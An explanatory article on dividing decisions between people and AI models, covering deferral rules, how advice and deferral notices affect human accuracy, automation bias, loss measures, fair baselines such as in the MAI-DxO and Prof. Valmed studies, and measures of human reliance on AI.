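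If the rarer class was as rare in the test images as in the training images, it made up only about 12% to 16% of the deferred cases, which is a different measure from the percentages above. Deferral would then give the radiologist a more even mix of classes than ordinary practice does.

The deferred cases can be badly lopsided when one kind of case is rare in the training data but common in use, as might happen if a hospital bought a model trained on a different population. Pesenti and colleagues created this situation by removing photographs of one type of galaxy from the training data. That type's share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90% under two of the rules, and from 46% to 67% under the rule that predicted human errors.

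They then asked 226 online participants to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or non-smooth. The images came from the same two pools for everyone, and only the proportions differed. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

| Share of smooth galaxies in the set | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 66% |
| 50% | 72% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 65% |

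Participants did worse on whichever type was more common. They did better on the rare type than people who saw mostly that type, but the rare type made up only 15 of their 150 images, so their overall accuracy still fell by about 10 percentage points.

Psychologists have described two effects that could make a lopsided set harder. One is the prevalence effect, a tendency to miss targets that rarely appear, typically in 10% of cases or fewer. Researchers have found it in airport security and breast screening. It predicts more errors on the rare type, but the opposite happened here.

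The test-taker's effect is named after multiple-choice exams. Students expect the correct answers to be mixed, so after several identical answers in a row they begin to doubt themselves and change one. This predicts more errors on the common type, and the galaxy results fit that prediction. In the mostly smooth set, 90% of the images were smooth. Someone who judged each image as the balanced group did would have called about 67% of them smooth, but the reported accuracies imply that the participants who saw this set called only about 57% smooth.

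In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Pesenti and colleagues also looked at participants' switches from one answer to the other. In the lopsided sets, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. This is weaker evidence that runs influenced people than it seems, because long runs in a mostly smooth set tend to be runs of "smooth", so the next switch is to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong in that set. Some decline in accuracy would therefore appear even if runs had no influence. The experiment is clearer evidence against the prevalence effect in this task than it is for the test-taker's effect.

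Professionals may respond differently because they know roughly how common each diagnosis is and sometimes learn the outcome. The prevalence effect could still matter for a radiologist searching for one rare cancer.

Even a modest effect can change whether deferral is worthwhile. In the skin example, if the mix of cases lowered the doctor's accuracy by 10 percentage points, deferring the 100 unpigmented lesions would prevent 15 errors instead of 25. Deferral would then be worthwhile only if a reading were worth doing to prevent an average of 0.15 errors, rather than 0.25. Records from before the deferral rule existed wouldn't show the drop in accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven, but they didn't test whether a warning helps.

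### What to tell people about a deferred case

Bondi and colleagues used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where the task was to say whether an animal was present. A model handled most photographs and deferred the 1% or so whose scores fell in an uncertain middle range. The researchers showed 198 online participants 80 deferred photographs each, divided among four kinds of message:

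| Accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% |

The figures for photographs with a prediction follow from averages in the paper.

Telling people that the model had deferred a photograph raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, although the notice gave no information about what the photograph showed. The researchers think participants guessed that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but didn't measure how long anyone took. They also didn't tell participants that the model had deferred every photograph, so the notice seemed to single some out. In a real queue of deferred cases, every case would carry the notice, and people might stop paying attention to it.

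Showing the prediction made people less accurate overall. Compared with showing no message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1. The gain was smaller because people agreed with most of the correct predictions even without seeing them, which left fewer answers to improve.

The researchers had chosen photographs on which the model was right exactly half the time, whereas it was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. If people responded in the same way to a more accurate model, showing them its predictions would improve their accuracy only once it was right on more than about 63% of deferred photographs. Advice on deferred cases will often be poor, because models tend to defer the cases they are likely to get wrong.

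Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same messages to work everywhere. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs also did better with the deferral notice, but they responded somewhat differently to the combinations of messages.

### Showing advice only where it helps

An organisation can also decide case by case whether to show the model's advice. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, call this selective disclosure. For each kind of case, they estimate

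benefit of showing advice = person's expected loss without it − person's expected loss with it

The best rule shows advice only where this benefit is positive, starting with the cases where it is largest if there is a limit on how often advice can appear. The benefit can be negative because advice may confuse or mislead a real person, whereas information value assumes an ideal decision-maker and can never be negative.

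Nobody can observe the same person judging the same case for the first time both with and without advice. The method therefore needs past cases that different people judged in each condition. It predicts errors separately for the two conditions and subtracts one prediction from the other. The researchers first tried it on existing records from two tasks:

| Accuracy | Never show advice | Always show advice | Show advice selectively |
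|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fraudulent emails | 79% | 76% | 81% (limit of 30% of cases) |
| Identifying objects in noisy photographs | 77% | 85% | 86% (limit of 90% of cases) |

The figures for selective advice come from the best of nine limits, so they slightly overstate its benefit, and the email result is based on only 200 test emails. On the emails, a simpler rule that showed advice when a classifier was most uncertain never did better than showing no advice. Such a rule identifies difficult cases but doesn't estimate whether advice would help.

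Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two live studies with 545 participants, in which either the rule chose when to show advice or participants requested it. On the photographs, accuracy was 80% when the rule chose and 77% when participants did. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, too close to tell which approach was better. Neither study included people who always or never saw advice, so the live results don't show whether selective disclosure beats those simpler policies.

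Participants followed 85% of the email advice they received without asking and 96% of the advice they asked for. To explain the difference, the researchers point to evidence that people think better of outcomes they have chosen. Another likely reason is that participants asked for advice mainly on emails they were unsure about, so they were more willing to accept it.

If the model's answer had been final wherever the rule displayed it, accuracy on the emails would have been 85%, but the model would then have been deciding those cases rather than advising on them.

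### Too much trust and too little

Following a model's advice too readily is often called automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which bad advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person, so changing the label may not protect readers much.

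The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment mentioned earlier seemed to have the opposite problem. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account, in which the same radiologists made two different mistakes.

All 227 radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, with the model's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. Most read different patients' X-rays in each condition. Another 33 read X-rays of the same 60 patients in all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and 35 read each patient's X-ray first without the model's probabilities and then with them. The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the majority view of five chest specialists, which they derived from the specialists' average probability.

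Clinical history, which the model didn't have access to, reduced the average error by 4%. When radiologists saw the model's probabilities, their assessments moved about 18% closer to the model's and they took about 4% longer, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

To find out how the radiologists weighed the advice, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation, in which log-odds are another way of expressing a probability:

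log-odds after advice = b × model's evidence + d × log-odds before advice

An ideal radiologist would set both weights to 1 and count only the evidence from the model that they didn't already have. The best-fitting weights were 0.26 for the model and 0.88 for the radiologist's own view. Suppose a radiologist starts at 50% and the model supplies new evidence strong enough to justify 90%. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist moves only to about 64%.

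This mistake, which the researchers call automation neglect, can't by itself explain why advice sometimes did harm. A radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, so they never do worse than they would without advice. The harm came from double-counting evidence, since the radiologists and the model had examined the same image.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a particular finding, and the model gives one patient a 30% probability of having it. The radiologist has already noticed a shadow and put the probability at 60%, and 45% of past cases with that pair of estimates turned out positive. The model's estimate should then lower the radiologist's to 45%, but a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will go above 60%, because 30% is higher than the 10% base rate.

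Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by comparing what the model's probability implied when taken alone with what it added to the radiologist's view:

| What the advice implied when taken alone | Share of assessments | Change in error with advice |
|---|---|---|
| A move in the right direction and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| A move in the right direction but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
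| A move in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

These changes are substantial relative to the average error of about 0.22, but they almost exactly cancel when weighted by their shares. Telling radiologists to trust the model more would increase the benefit in the first row and probably the harm in the other two.

However, the weights may not describe how people respond to advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to estimate the probability that someone in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely to be over 21 or not. People changed their estimates most when the advice contradicted a firm view, less when they were unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a firm view. The equation predicts the largest changes when the initial estimate is near 50%, and two alternative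 models fitted the answers better. Describing the AI's training and accuracy to half of the participants didn't remove the pattern.

These participants were lay people who received a brief verdict, while the radiologists saw probabilities. But if the same pattern holds for radiologists, it would help explain why advice made their judgments worse when they had been confident that a finding was absent. An expert's view may be most vulnerable to contradictory advice when it is firm and correct.

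Agarwal and colleagues concluded that radiologists and the model should mostly decide separate cases. They calculated the best way to divide cases of one finding, airspace opacity, between the model, an unaided radiologist and an assisted one, valuing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed finding cost less than $100, the model should decide nearly every case. If it cost far more, radiologists should take part in about half, usually without seeing the model's prediction. But if radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, they would decide 79% of cases with the model's help when a missed finding cost $10,000. The case against assisted reading therefore depends on radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence, which training might correct.

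The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read difficult cases selected for them as accurately as they read those cases in a mixture. The researchers acknowledge that people may change their expectations once a system selects difficult cases for them. They also caution that the conclusion may not apply to generative AI. Results varied among individual radiologists, 48% of whom improved with assistance.

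Evidence from ordinary practice is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied radiologists using AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Their disagreements with the model fell sharply and then levelled off, perhaps because they had learned when to trust it or because they had stopped questioning it. They accepted negative results more readily than positive ones. But follow-up scans supported them more often when they overruled a negative result than when they overruled a positive one, which suggests that their doubts about negative results were worth encouraging.

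### Choosing a model with predictable errors

People would find it easier to decide when to trust a model if its errors followed a pattern they could recognise. For this reason, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that a less accurate model can be the better choice.

Suppose a bank's staff can either accept a model's answer on a loan application or work through the application themselves. When they work through it themselves, they are right 96% of the time. A correct decision adds 1 point, an error subtracts 1 point, and working through an application subtracts half a point. The bank tries two models on 100 applications, 25 of them from self-employed people.

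| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers alone | 90 | 85 |
| Where its errors occur | Evenly across all applications | Only among the self-employed |
| Applications staff work through | 0 | 25 |
| Errors by the team | 10 | 1 |
| Team's score | 80 | 85.5 |

With model A, staff have no reason to check one application over another, and checking all of them would lose more than it gained. With model B, they check the self-employed applicants and accept the model's advice on the rest. If they accepted all of model B's advice because they didn't know where it fails, the team would score only 70. The benefit therefore depends on staff learning where the model fails.

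Bansal and colleagues trained models directly on the team's expected score. They simulated users whose accuracy was the same on every case and who accepted the model's answer whenever its confidence was high enough. The expected score rose on most datasets, though the model's own accuracy often fell. But the expected score depends on the model's stated probabilities, and the score from the actual decisions fell on all four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. On one credit dataset, the retrained simple model became so uncertain that users would have had to decide every application themselves.

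The argument is sound, as the bank example shows, but the training method didn't produce the promised improvement and no real people took part. An organisation choosing between two finished models can use the idea more easily than a developer can train for it. The organisation can show staff examples of each model's answers, then test whether they can tell which new answers are wrong.

### Design choices to make and test

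The safest starting point is to measure people's accuracy under the conditions in which they will work. A clinic can run its routing rule for a trial period with the real queue and messages, then replace the old estimates of its doctors' accuracy with the results. If deferral changes how the doctors perform, the rule may need to defer different cases, and the clinic should then measure again.

When the model defers a case, a reasonable default is to tell the doctor that it deferred, provide information the model lacked, such as the patient's history, and keep the prediction hidden. The clinic can make exceptions for kinds of case where its own records show that doctors do better with the prediction. To get those records, the clinic needs some doctors to judge the cases with the prediction and others to judge them without it. When the clinic shows a prediction, saying what evidence the model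 used may reduce double-counting, but none of these studies tested whether that is enough.

Warning people that most of their cases have the same answer might restore their accuracy, or it might make them give that answer too readily and miss the rare case. Showing advice only on request seems to make people more willing to follow it, but they don't always ask when they need it. Researchers also haven't settled whether the person or the model should give an opinion first. The experiments on messages and selective disclosure used online participants and short sessions, so they can't show whether professionals would develop different habits, or lose skill, over months of use.

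## Choosing the measure of loss and the baselines

Ways of dividing decisions between people and AI models are usually compared by accuracy. Because accuracy weights every error equally, it can rank the worse system higher.

### How much worse is a miss than a false alarm?

Of 1,000 people, 50 are ill. System X misses 10 of them and raises 40 false alarms. System Y misses 5 and raises 65. A third option is to skip the test and call everyone healthy. The last three columns show each option's total loss when a false alarm counts as 1 point and a miss counts as 1, 5 or 20.

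| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Miss = 1 | Miss = 5 | Miss = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 10 | 40 | 95.0% | 50 | 90 | 240 |
| System Y | 5 | 65 | 93.0% | 70 | 90 | 165 |
| Everyone called healthy | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |

Judged by accuracy, X beats Y but is no better than having no test at all. Write k for the cost of a miss, measured in false alarms. The total loss is then 10k + 40 for X and 5k + 65 for Y, so Y is better when

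5k + 65 < 10k + 40, which means k > 5

Y finds five more ill people than X but raises 25 more false alarms, so Y is better if a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. Calling everyone healthy is better than using X only if a miss does less harm than a false alarm (k < 1).

The value of k also determines when a model should raise an alarm. If a calibrated model estimates that a patient has probability p of being ill, clearing the patient has an expected loss of p × k and raising the alarm has an expected loss of 1 − p. The alarm is worth raising when p is above 1/(k + 1), about 17% if k is 5 and about 5% if k is 20. A developer who leaves the threshold at 50% is setting k to 1, perhaps without realising it.

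The right value of k is a judgement about harm, so no dataset contains it. A clinic can ask doctors and patients how many healthy people they would call back to find one more who is ill. They often don't need to agree on a figure. If their answers range from 10 to 50, for example, Y has the lower loss at every value in that range.

### What the other measures leave out

Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. X catches 80% of the ill and clears 95.8% of the healthy, while Y catches 90% and clears 93.2%. Neither system is better on both measures, so somebody still has to weigh missed cases against false alarms, and which system is better depends on how common the illness is.

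| Share of people who are ill | Y is better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26 false alarms |
| 5% | 5 false alarms |
| 20% | About 1 false alarm |

If one miss is as bad as 10 false alarms (k = 10), X is the better choice for screening a population where 1% are ill, and Y is better in a clinic where 20% are. A hospital therefore can't decide which system to buy from the supplier's sensitivity and specificity alone. It also needs the rate of illness among its own patients and its own value of k.

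The F1 score, common in machine learning papers, combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are genuine. It improves on accuracy because the policy of calling everyone healthy scores zero. But it counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so X (0.62) still ranks above Y (0.56).

When a model decides only some of the cases, developers often plot its error rate against its coverage. The 1,000 skin lesions from the routing example illustrate a problem with this plot. As coverage falls, the model first hands over the unpigmented lesions, then the atypical ones.

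| Coverage | Lesions the doctor reads | Model's error rate on the lesions it keeps | Team's error rate on all lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 500 | 4.0% | 13.5% |
| 0% | 1,000 | – | 20.0% |

In the third column, the model looks better the fewer cases it answers. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, point out that plotting this measure makes it seem best for the model never to answer. They propose plotting the measure in the last column instead, which adds the doctors' errors on the deferred cases. Here, that curve is lowest at 90% coverage, and a hospital can use it to see how much it would lose by deferring more or fewer cases.

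They drew these curves for ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, using tissue diagnoses as the truth and about 14 doctors' readings of each exam. At its best coverage, every version of the team outperformed both the doctors and the model. With images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, F1 rose by about 4% while the doctors' workload fell by 75%. These peaks are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers located them on the same cases they used to report the results. Teams generally needed more readings by doctors at new hospitals and with new machines, so a coverage level that was best on old data may be too high elsewhere. The doctors had read ordinary cases, so the curves can't show any change in behaviour that deferral might cause.

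Models often give probabilities instead of verdicts, and these need a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if a forecaster's expected loss is lowest when they report exactly what they believe. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), has this property. If the true chance is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected loss is

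(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the second is unavoidable. The plain distance between the probability and the outcome isn't a proper loss. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected loss of 0.42, while one who says 100% has an expected loss of 0.30. Gao and colleagues used this distance to score answers in their chest X-ray routing experiment, so a method could have scored well there partly by giving more extreme probabilities.

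Even a proper score doesn't measure whether an error changes the decision. Suppose a clinic acts on any probability above 17%. Lowering an ill patient's probability from 90% to 60% adds 0.15 to the Brier score, but the clinic still acts. Lowering another ill patient's from 18% to 15% adds only 0.05, but the clinic now sends that patient home. Konuk and colleagues found a similar mismatch with temperature scaling, a simple recalibration method. It did poorly on the usual measures of a model's certainty, yet produced the best team on familiar kinds of scan, although the differences between methods were small.

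None of these measures includes the person's time. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial in which the main benefit was saving time. Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written rheumatology cases in their usual way or with Prof. Valmed, a language model with European clearance for medical use. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

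| | Physicians, usual methods | Physicians with Prof. Valmed | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 39.2% | 49.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 206 seconds | 94 seconds | – |

Neither difference in accuracy between the two groups of physicians was statistically significant, but the assisted group took less than half as long. A short-staffed department might reasonably buy the system for that alone. But the trial didn't establish that accuracy was equal. With roughly 120 diagnoses in each group, the true effect on the accuracy of the leading diagnosis could plausibly range from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 10. To show that a model saves time without harming patients, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a drop in accuracy they would tolerate, then run a trial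 big enough to rule out a drop that large.

The physicians' confidence also rose faster than their accuracy. Before they consulted Prof. Valmed, their average confidence was 39% and their accuracy 22%. Afterwards, their confidence was 57% and their accuracy 33%, so the gap widened from 17 points to 24. The researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance, and the physicians may have saved some of their time by checking less. Lee argues in *From Accuracy to Readiness* (2026) that evaluations should measure reliance directly as well as the model's accuracy.

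Finally, an average can hide how errors are divided among groups. Suppose a bank's staff, working alone, misjudge 8% of applicants in both a group of 800 and a group of 200, or 80 people in total. With a model's help, they misjudge 4% of the larger group and 12% of the smaller one, or 56 people. Total errors have fallen by 30%, but errors in the smaller group have risen by half, from 16 to 24. The bank should report wrongful refusals and bad loans separately for each group, since even with equal error rates, one group may get the wrongful refusals and the other the bad loans. It also needs enough cases, because a rise of 8 errors among 200 people could easily be chance.

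### Scores that credit a model for handing over a case

Ordinary accuracy gives a developer no reason to let a model admit uncertainty. A confident wrong answer and a hesitant one both count as one error, so guessing can never lower the score. *Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes counting an appropriate deferral as correct, which leaves confident wrong answers as the only failures. The denominator is still the total number of cases, so the new scores can be compared directly with the standard ones.

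The researchers tested the idea on systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question. Six leading models had to decide which of 2,729 studies belonged in five reviews. The model with the highest recall (the share of relevant studies it included, also called sensitivity) achieved this by confidently including too many studies. It rarely deferred and had the highest rate of confident errors, so it ranked among the weakest on the new scores. The best-calibrated model came first on all of them, and the ranking was the same at every confidence threshold the researchers set.

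That last result rules out a conveniently chosen threshold as the explanation. It doesn't show that the best-calibrated model would produce the best reviews, because the quality of a review also depends on what happens to the studies the model hands over. The following invented example has 1,000 cases.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases deferred | 50 | 400 |
| Errors on the cases it keeps | 60 | 20 |
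| Errors if it had to answer everything | 80 | 150 |
| Ordinary accuracy | **92.0%** | 85.0% |
| Accuracy with deferrals counted as correct | 94.0% | **98.0%** |
| Team's accuracy if the person is right on 80% of deferred cases | **93.0%** | 90.0% |
| Team's accuracy if the person is right on 95% of deferred cases | 93.8% | **96.0%** |

Ordinary accuracy alone would not show a buyer how often each model defers the cases it would get wrong. Model 2 deferred 130 of 150 such cases, which raises its score by 13 points on the other measure, whereas Model 1 deferred only 20 of 80.

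But if we count every deferral as correct, we assume that the person who receives the case is always right and that their time has no value. By this measure, a model that deferred every case would never fail. In this example, Model 2 produces the better team only if the person's error rate on deferred cases, plus the time per reading expressed as an equivalent number of errors, is below 11.4%. Bondi's and Pesenti's experiments give reason to doubt that people handle deferred cases as well as ordinary ones.

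The loss that Mozannar and colleagues use avoids the assumption by scoring the person's own answer whenever the model defers. Calculating it requires records of those answers, which a supplier testing a model before sale won't have. Deferral-aware scores are a reasonable substitute at that stage, especially where a careful expert will examine every deferred case. The framework's developers want these scores included in a minimum reporting standard. A buyer should also ask what share of cases the model defers, then add an estimate of its own staff's errors and time.

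### Baselines that flatter a result

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, shows how much a result can depend on the people chosen for comparison. In 2025 the company reported that the system had solved 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 20% for 21 experienced physicians. As mentioned earlier, the physicians couldn't use books, colleagues or the internet, and Fortune (2025) reported that they couldn't use generative AI either. The restrictions were partly practical, since the published cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had removed the core resources of modern medicine, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions.

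A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, partly answered this by including results for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the figures:

| Comparison | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, physicians without references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
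| Complex cases, physicians with references | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| More typical emergency department cases | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

Access to references removed nearly a quarter of the gap on complex cases. The system still has a large lead. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) describes it as "more than twice as accurate", which is a fairer summary than the fourfold advantage reported in 2025. The advantage is even smaller on more typical cases.

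The physicians were also individuals, whereas a hospital would normally send cases this hard to specialists, often working as a team. An average generalist is the right baseline for a clinic that has only generalists, but a teaching hospital needs to know how the system compares with the best expert it could call. The top physician in the 2025 study scored 41%, twice the average, but each physician had attempted only about 36 cases, so some of that lead was probably luck. It is safer to choose the best expert on one set of cases and measure their performance on another.

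The published comparison includes no physicians working *with* MAI-DxO, so it can't show whether a team would do better or worse than the system alone. A planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent assessments. This could provide the joint error table and both baselines under realistic conditions, but it won't measure how a team performs.

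More often, trials leave out the model working alone. The Prof. Valmed trial included it, and the model's leading diagnosis was right exactly as often as the assisted physicians' was, so there is no sign that the physicians improved on it. The score covers three equally weighted diseases, however, and other diseases might give a different result. Without the model-alone baseline, the trial would have shown only that the model saved time. The same baseline is needed to calculate how much each party contributed to a team's result, which is a separate step.

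The same trial shows that the choice of human baseline can reverse the conclusion. The assisted physicians improved on their own first answers by 11 percentage points but did slightly worse than colleagues working in their usual way. The first comparison shows that the model was better than no help, but a hospital needs the second because its physicians already have other sources of help.

Hindsight can make a baseline unfair as well. Imagine 1,000 patients who each have a 2% chance of a serious illness, with nothing to tell them apart, and a measure of loss that counts a miss as much as 20 false alarms. Sending everyone home gives a loss of 20 × 20 = 400, and admitting everyone gives 980. A doctor who sends them all home has made the best possible decision every time, but 20 of those decisions will look like mistakes afterwards. This unavoidable loss matters little when comparing the person,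 the model and the team on the same cases, because it is part of all three scores. It matters when a reviewer judges a single decision or a manager sets a target of no misses. The reviewer should ask what an ideal decision-maker would have done with the information available at the time.

Hindsight can also affect the test cases. Doctors write up published cases once they know the diagnosis, so they tend to include the details that turned out to matter. Microsoft's simulation reduces this problem by opening with a short summary and revealing findings only on request. But when a physician or the system ordered a test that the original case didn't mention, a language model made up a plausible result.

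Different decisions therefore call for different baselines:

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Should the organisation adopt the model? | Current practice, with the books, colleagues and software that staff already use |
| Should a person stay involved? | The model alone, on the same cases |
| Would it be better to pay for more expertise? | The best expert or panel the organisation could realistically use |
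| Was a particular decision a mistake? | The best decision possible with the information available at the time |

### Whether complementarity should be the goal

Researchers disagree about whether a team should aim for complementarity, even when the measure is good and the baselines are fair. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, from January 2026, argues that complementarity is a poor goal by itself.

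One objection is that complementarity is only relative. If the person is wrong in 45% of cases, the model in 40% and the team in 38%, the team counts as complementary, though no hospital should use it. If the model never makes an error, no team can be complementary, even though a person who accepts all its answers would never be wrong. That case is extreme, but the room for complementarity shrinks as models improve.

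Complementarity also doesn't account for the extra time and attention a gain takes. Because researchers calculate it over a whole dataset, the total can hide a failure in one group. The paper also points out that nobody can calculate complementarity until the true answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whose judgement to follow for a current patient.

The paper instead proposes treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, alongside tests at new sites, results for each group, staff training and careful handling of software updates. It also recommends aiming for "efficient complementarity", in which the improvement justifies the effort required.

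The objection about cost can be met by including the cost of readings in the loss. In the mammography example at the start, the team's loss was 0.040 and the model's was 0.043. If each of the 1,000 readings costs as much as 0.005 of an error, the team's loss rises to 0.045 and the complementarity disappears, as it should. The other objections need different remedies. An organisation can set a maximum acceptable loss that applies whatever the baselines are, and check every group separately. A routing rule built from past results can help with the individual patient, which no measure of loss can do.

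Most AI benchmarks compare a model working alone with a person working alone, and researchers treat a task as solved once the model does better. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (ICML 2026), Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that this steers developers towards replacing people, and that measuring how well people perform with AI would lead to more useful systems and better results for society.

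They answer the objection that trials with real participants are slow and expensive by proposing to save them for systems close to deployment. They would keep tests of models alone as a cheap first screen and use simulated people while developing a design. Their suggested first experiment would give real software problems to people alone, AI alone and two kinds of team. It would also test participants without help before and after, to see whether working with AI had improved their own skills. They acknowledge that results will vary with participants' skill at working with AI, which researchers would also need to measure.

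The claim that better benchmarks would lead to better social outcomes is a prediction that the paper doesn't test. The experimental design is valuable even to someone who doubts the prediction, because it includes both baselines. Microsoft tested only models against people, which can't show what a team would achieve. A study that tested only teams couldn't show whether the model would do better alone.

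The two papers agree that evaluations should cover much more than accuracy, but they differ on what it should mean if a team fails to beat the model. Kulveit and colleagues would see a reason to build AI that works better with people. The other paper holds that a team can be reliable without complementarity, so the result needn't count as a failure. A hospital with patients to treat now has to choose between the team and the model alone. If the team has the higher loss, keeping the person makes sense only if they provide something the loss leaves out, such as explaining the decision to the patient or keeping up skills the hospital will need when the model is unavailable. The hospital can put a value on these benefits and include them in the loss, and should do so before it knows which arrangement they would favour.

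## Working out what each party contributed

Comparing a team's loss with the two baselines shows whether a person and a model do better together than alone, but not how. Two teams can have the same loss but work in ways that lead to very different results once something changes.

### Two teams with the same score

Of the 1,000 loan applications in the joint error table, the loan officer and the model are both right on 720, only the officer is right on 80, only the model is right on 130, and both are wrong on 70. Two hypothetical officers, Ana and Ben, each have exactly this record when they work alone. Each answers first, then sees the model's answer, and reconsiders only if the two answers differ, which happens in 210 cases.

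Ana adopts 78 of the model's 130 better answers and gives up 20 of her own 80. Ben adopts all 130 but gives up 72 of his own 80. Their correct decisions are:

- Ana: 720 + 78 + 60 = 858
- Ben: 720 + 130 + 8 = 858

Both teams score 85.8%, better than the officers' 80% and the model's 85%, so both achieve complementarity. But Ben ends up with the model's answer in 992 of the 1,000 cases and Ana in 888, so they aren't interchangeable, and a bank couldn't tell that from the scores alone.

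Now suppose the economy changes, and the model gets 100 cases wrong that both it and the officer used to get right. The officer still gets them right. If Ana and Ben don't change their habits, she still keeps 75% of her right answers when the model disagrees, and he keeps 10%. Ana's team gets 620 + 78 + 135 = 833 cases right, and Ben's gets 620 + 130 + 18 = 768, which is fewer than Ben would get right without the model.

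His habits aren't worse in every situation, though. Suppose the model improves instead, and now gets 40 of the 80 cases right that only the officer got right before.

| Accuracy | Model gets worse | Original model | Model improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Model alone | 75.0% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Ana with the model | 83.3% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Ben with the model | 76.8% | 85.8% | 89.4% |

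Ben's results rise and fall with the model's. Ana's change much less, which protects the bank from a bad model but wastes some of the benefit of a good one. Either of them might notice a change in the model's performance and adjust, but a bank shouldn't count on that when outcomes take years to arrive.

### Measuring reliance

Two ratios capture the difference between Ana and Ben. Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced them in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

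- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person starts out wrong and the model is right, the share in which the person ends up right.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person starts out right and the model is wrong, the share in which the person stays right.

For people who reconsider only when the model disagrees, these ratios and the joint error table determine the team's result on yes-or-no cases:

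correct decisions = both right + (relative AI reliance × only the model right) + (relative self-reliance × only the person right)

This is the formula behind the table above. A bank can use it to estimate how its staff would do with a replacement model, as long as their habits stay the same.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several other measures that researchers use. Here is how Ana and Ben score with the original model:

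| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all cases | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy on cases where the first answer differed from the model's | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| Agreement fraction (final answers that match the model's) | 88.8% | 99.2% |
| Switch fraction (disagreements in which the officer adopts the model's answer) | 46.7% | 96.2% |
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 10% |

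Looking only at disagreements doesn't help if we still count only correct answers. The agreement and switch fractions show that Ben follows the model more, but they don't show whether he should. If the model were right in 96% of disagreements, a switch fraction of 96% could be ideal.

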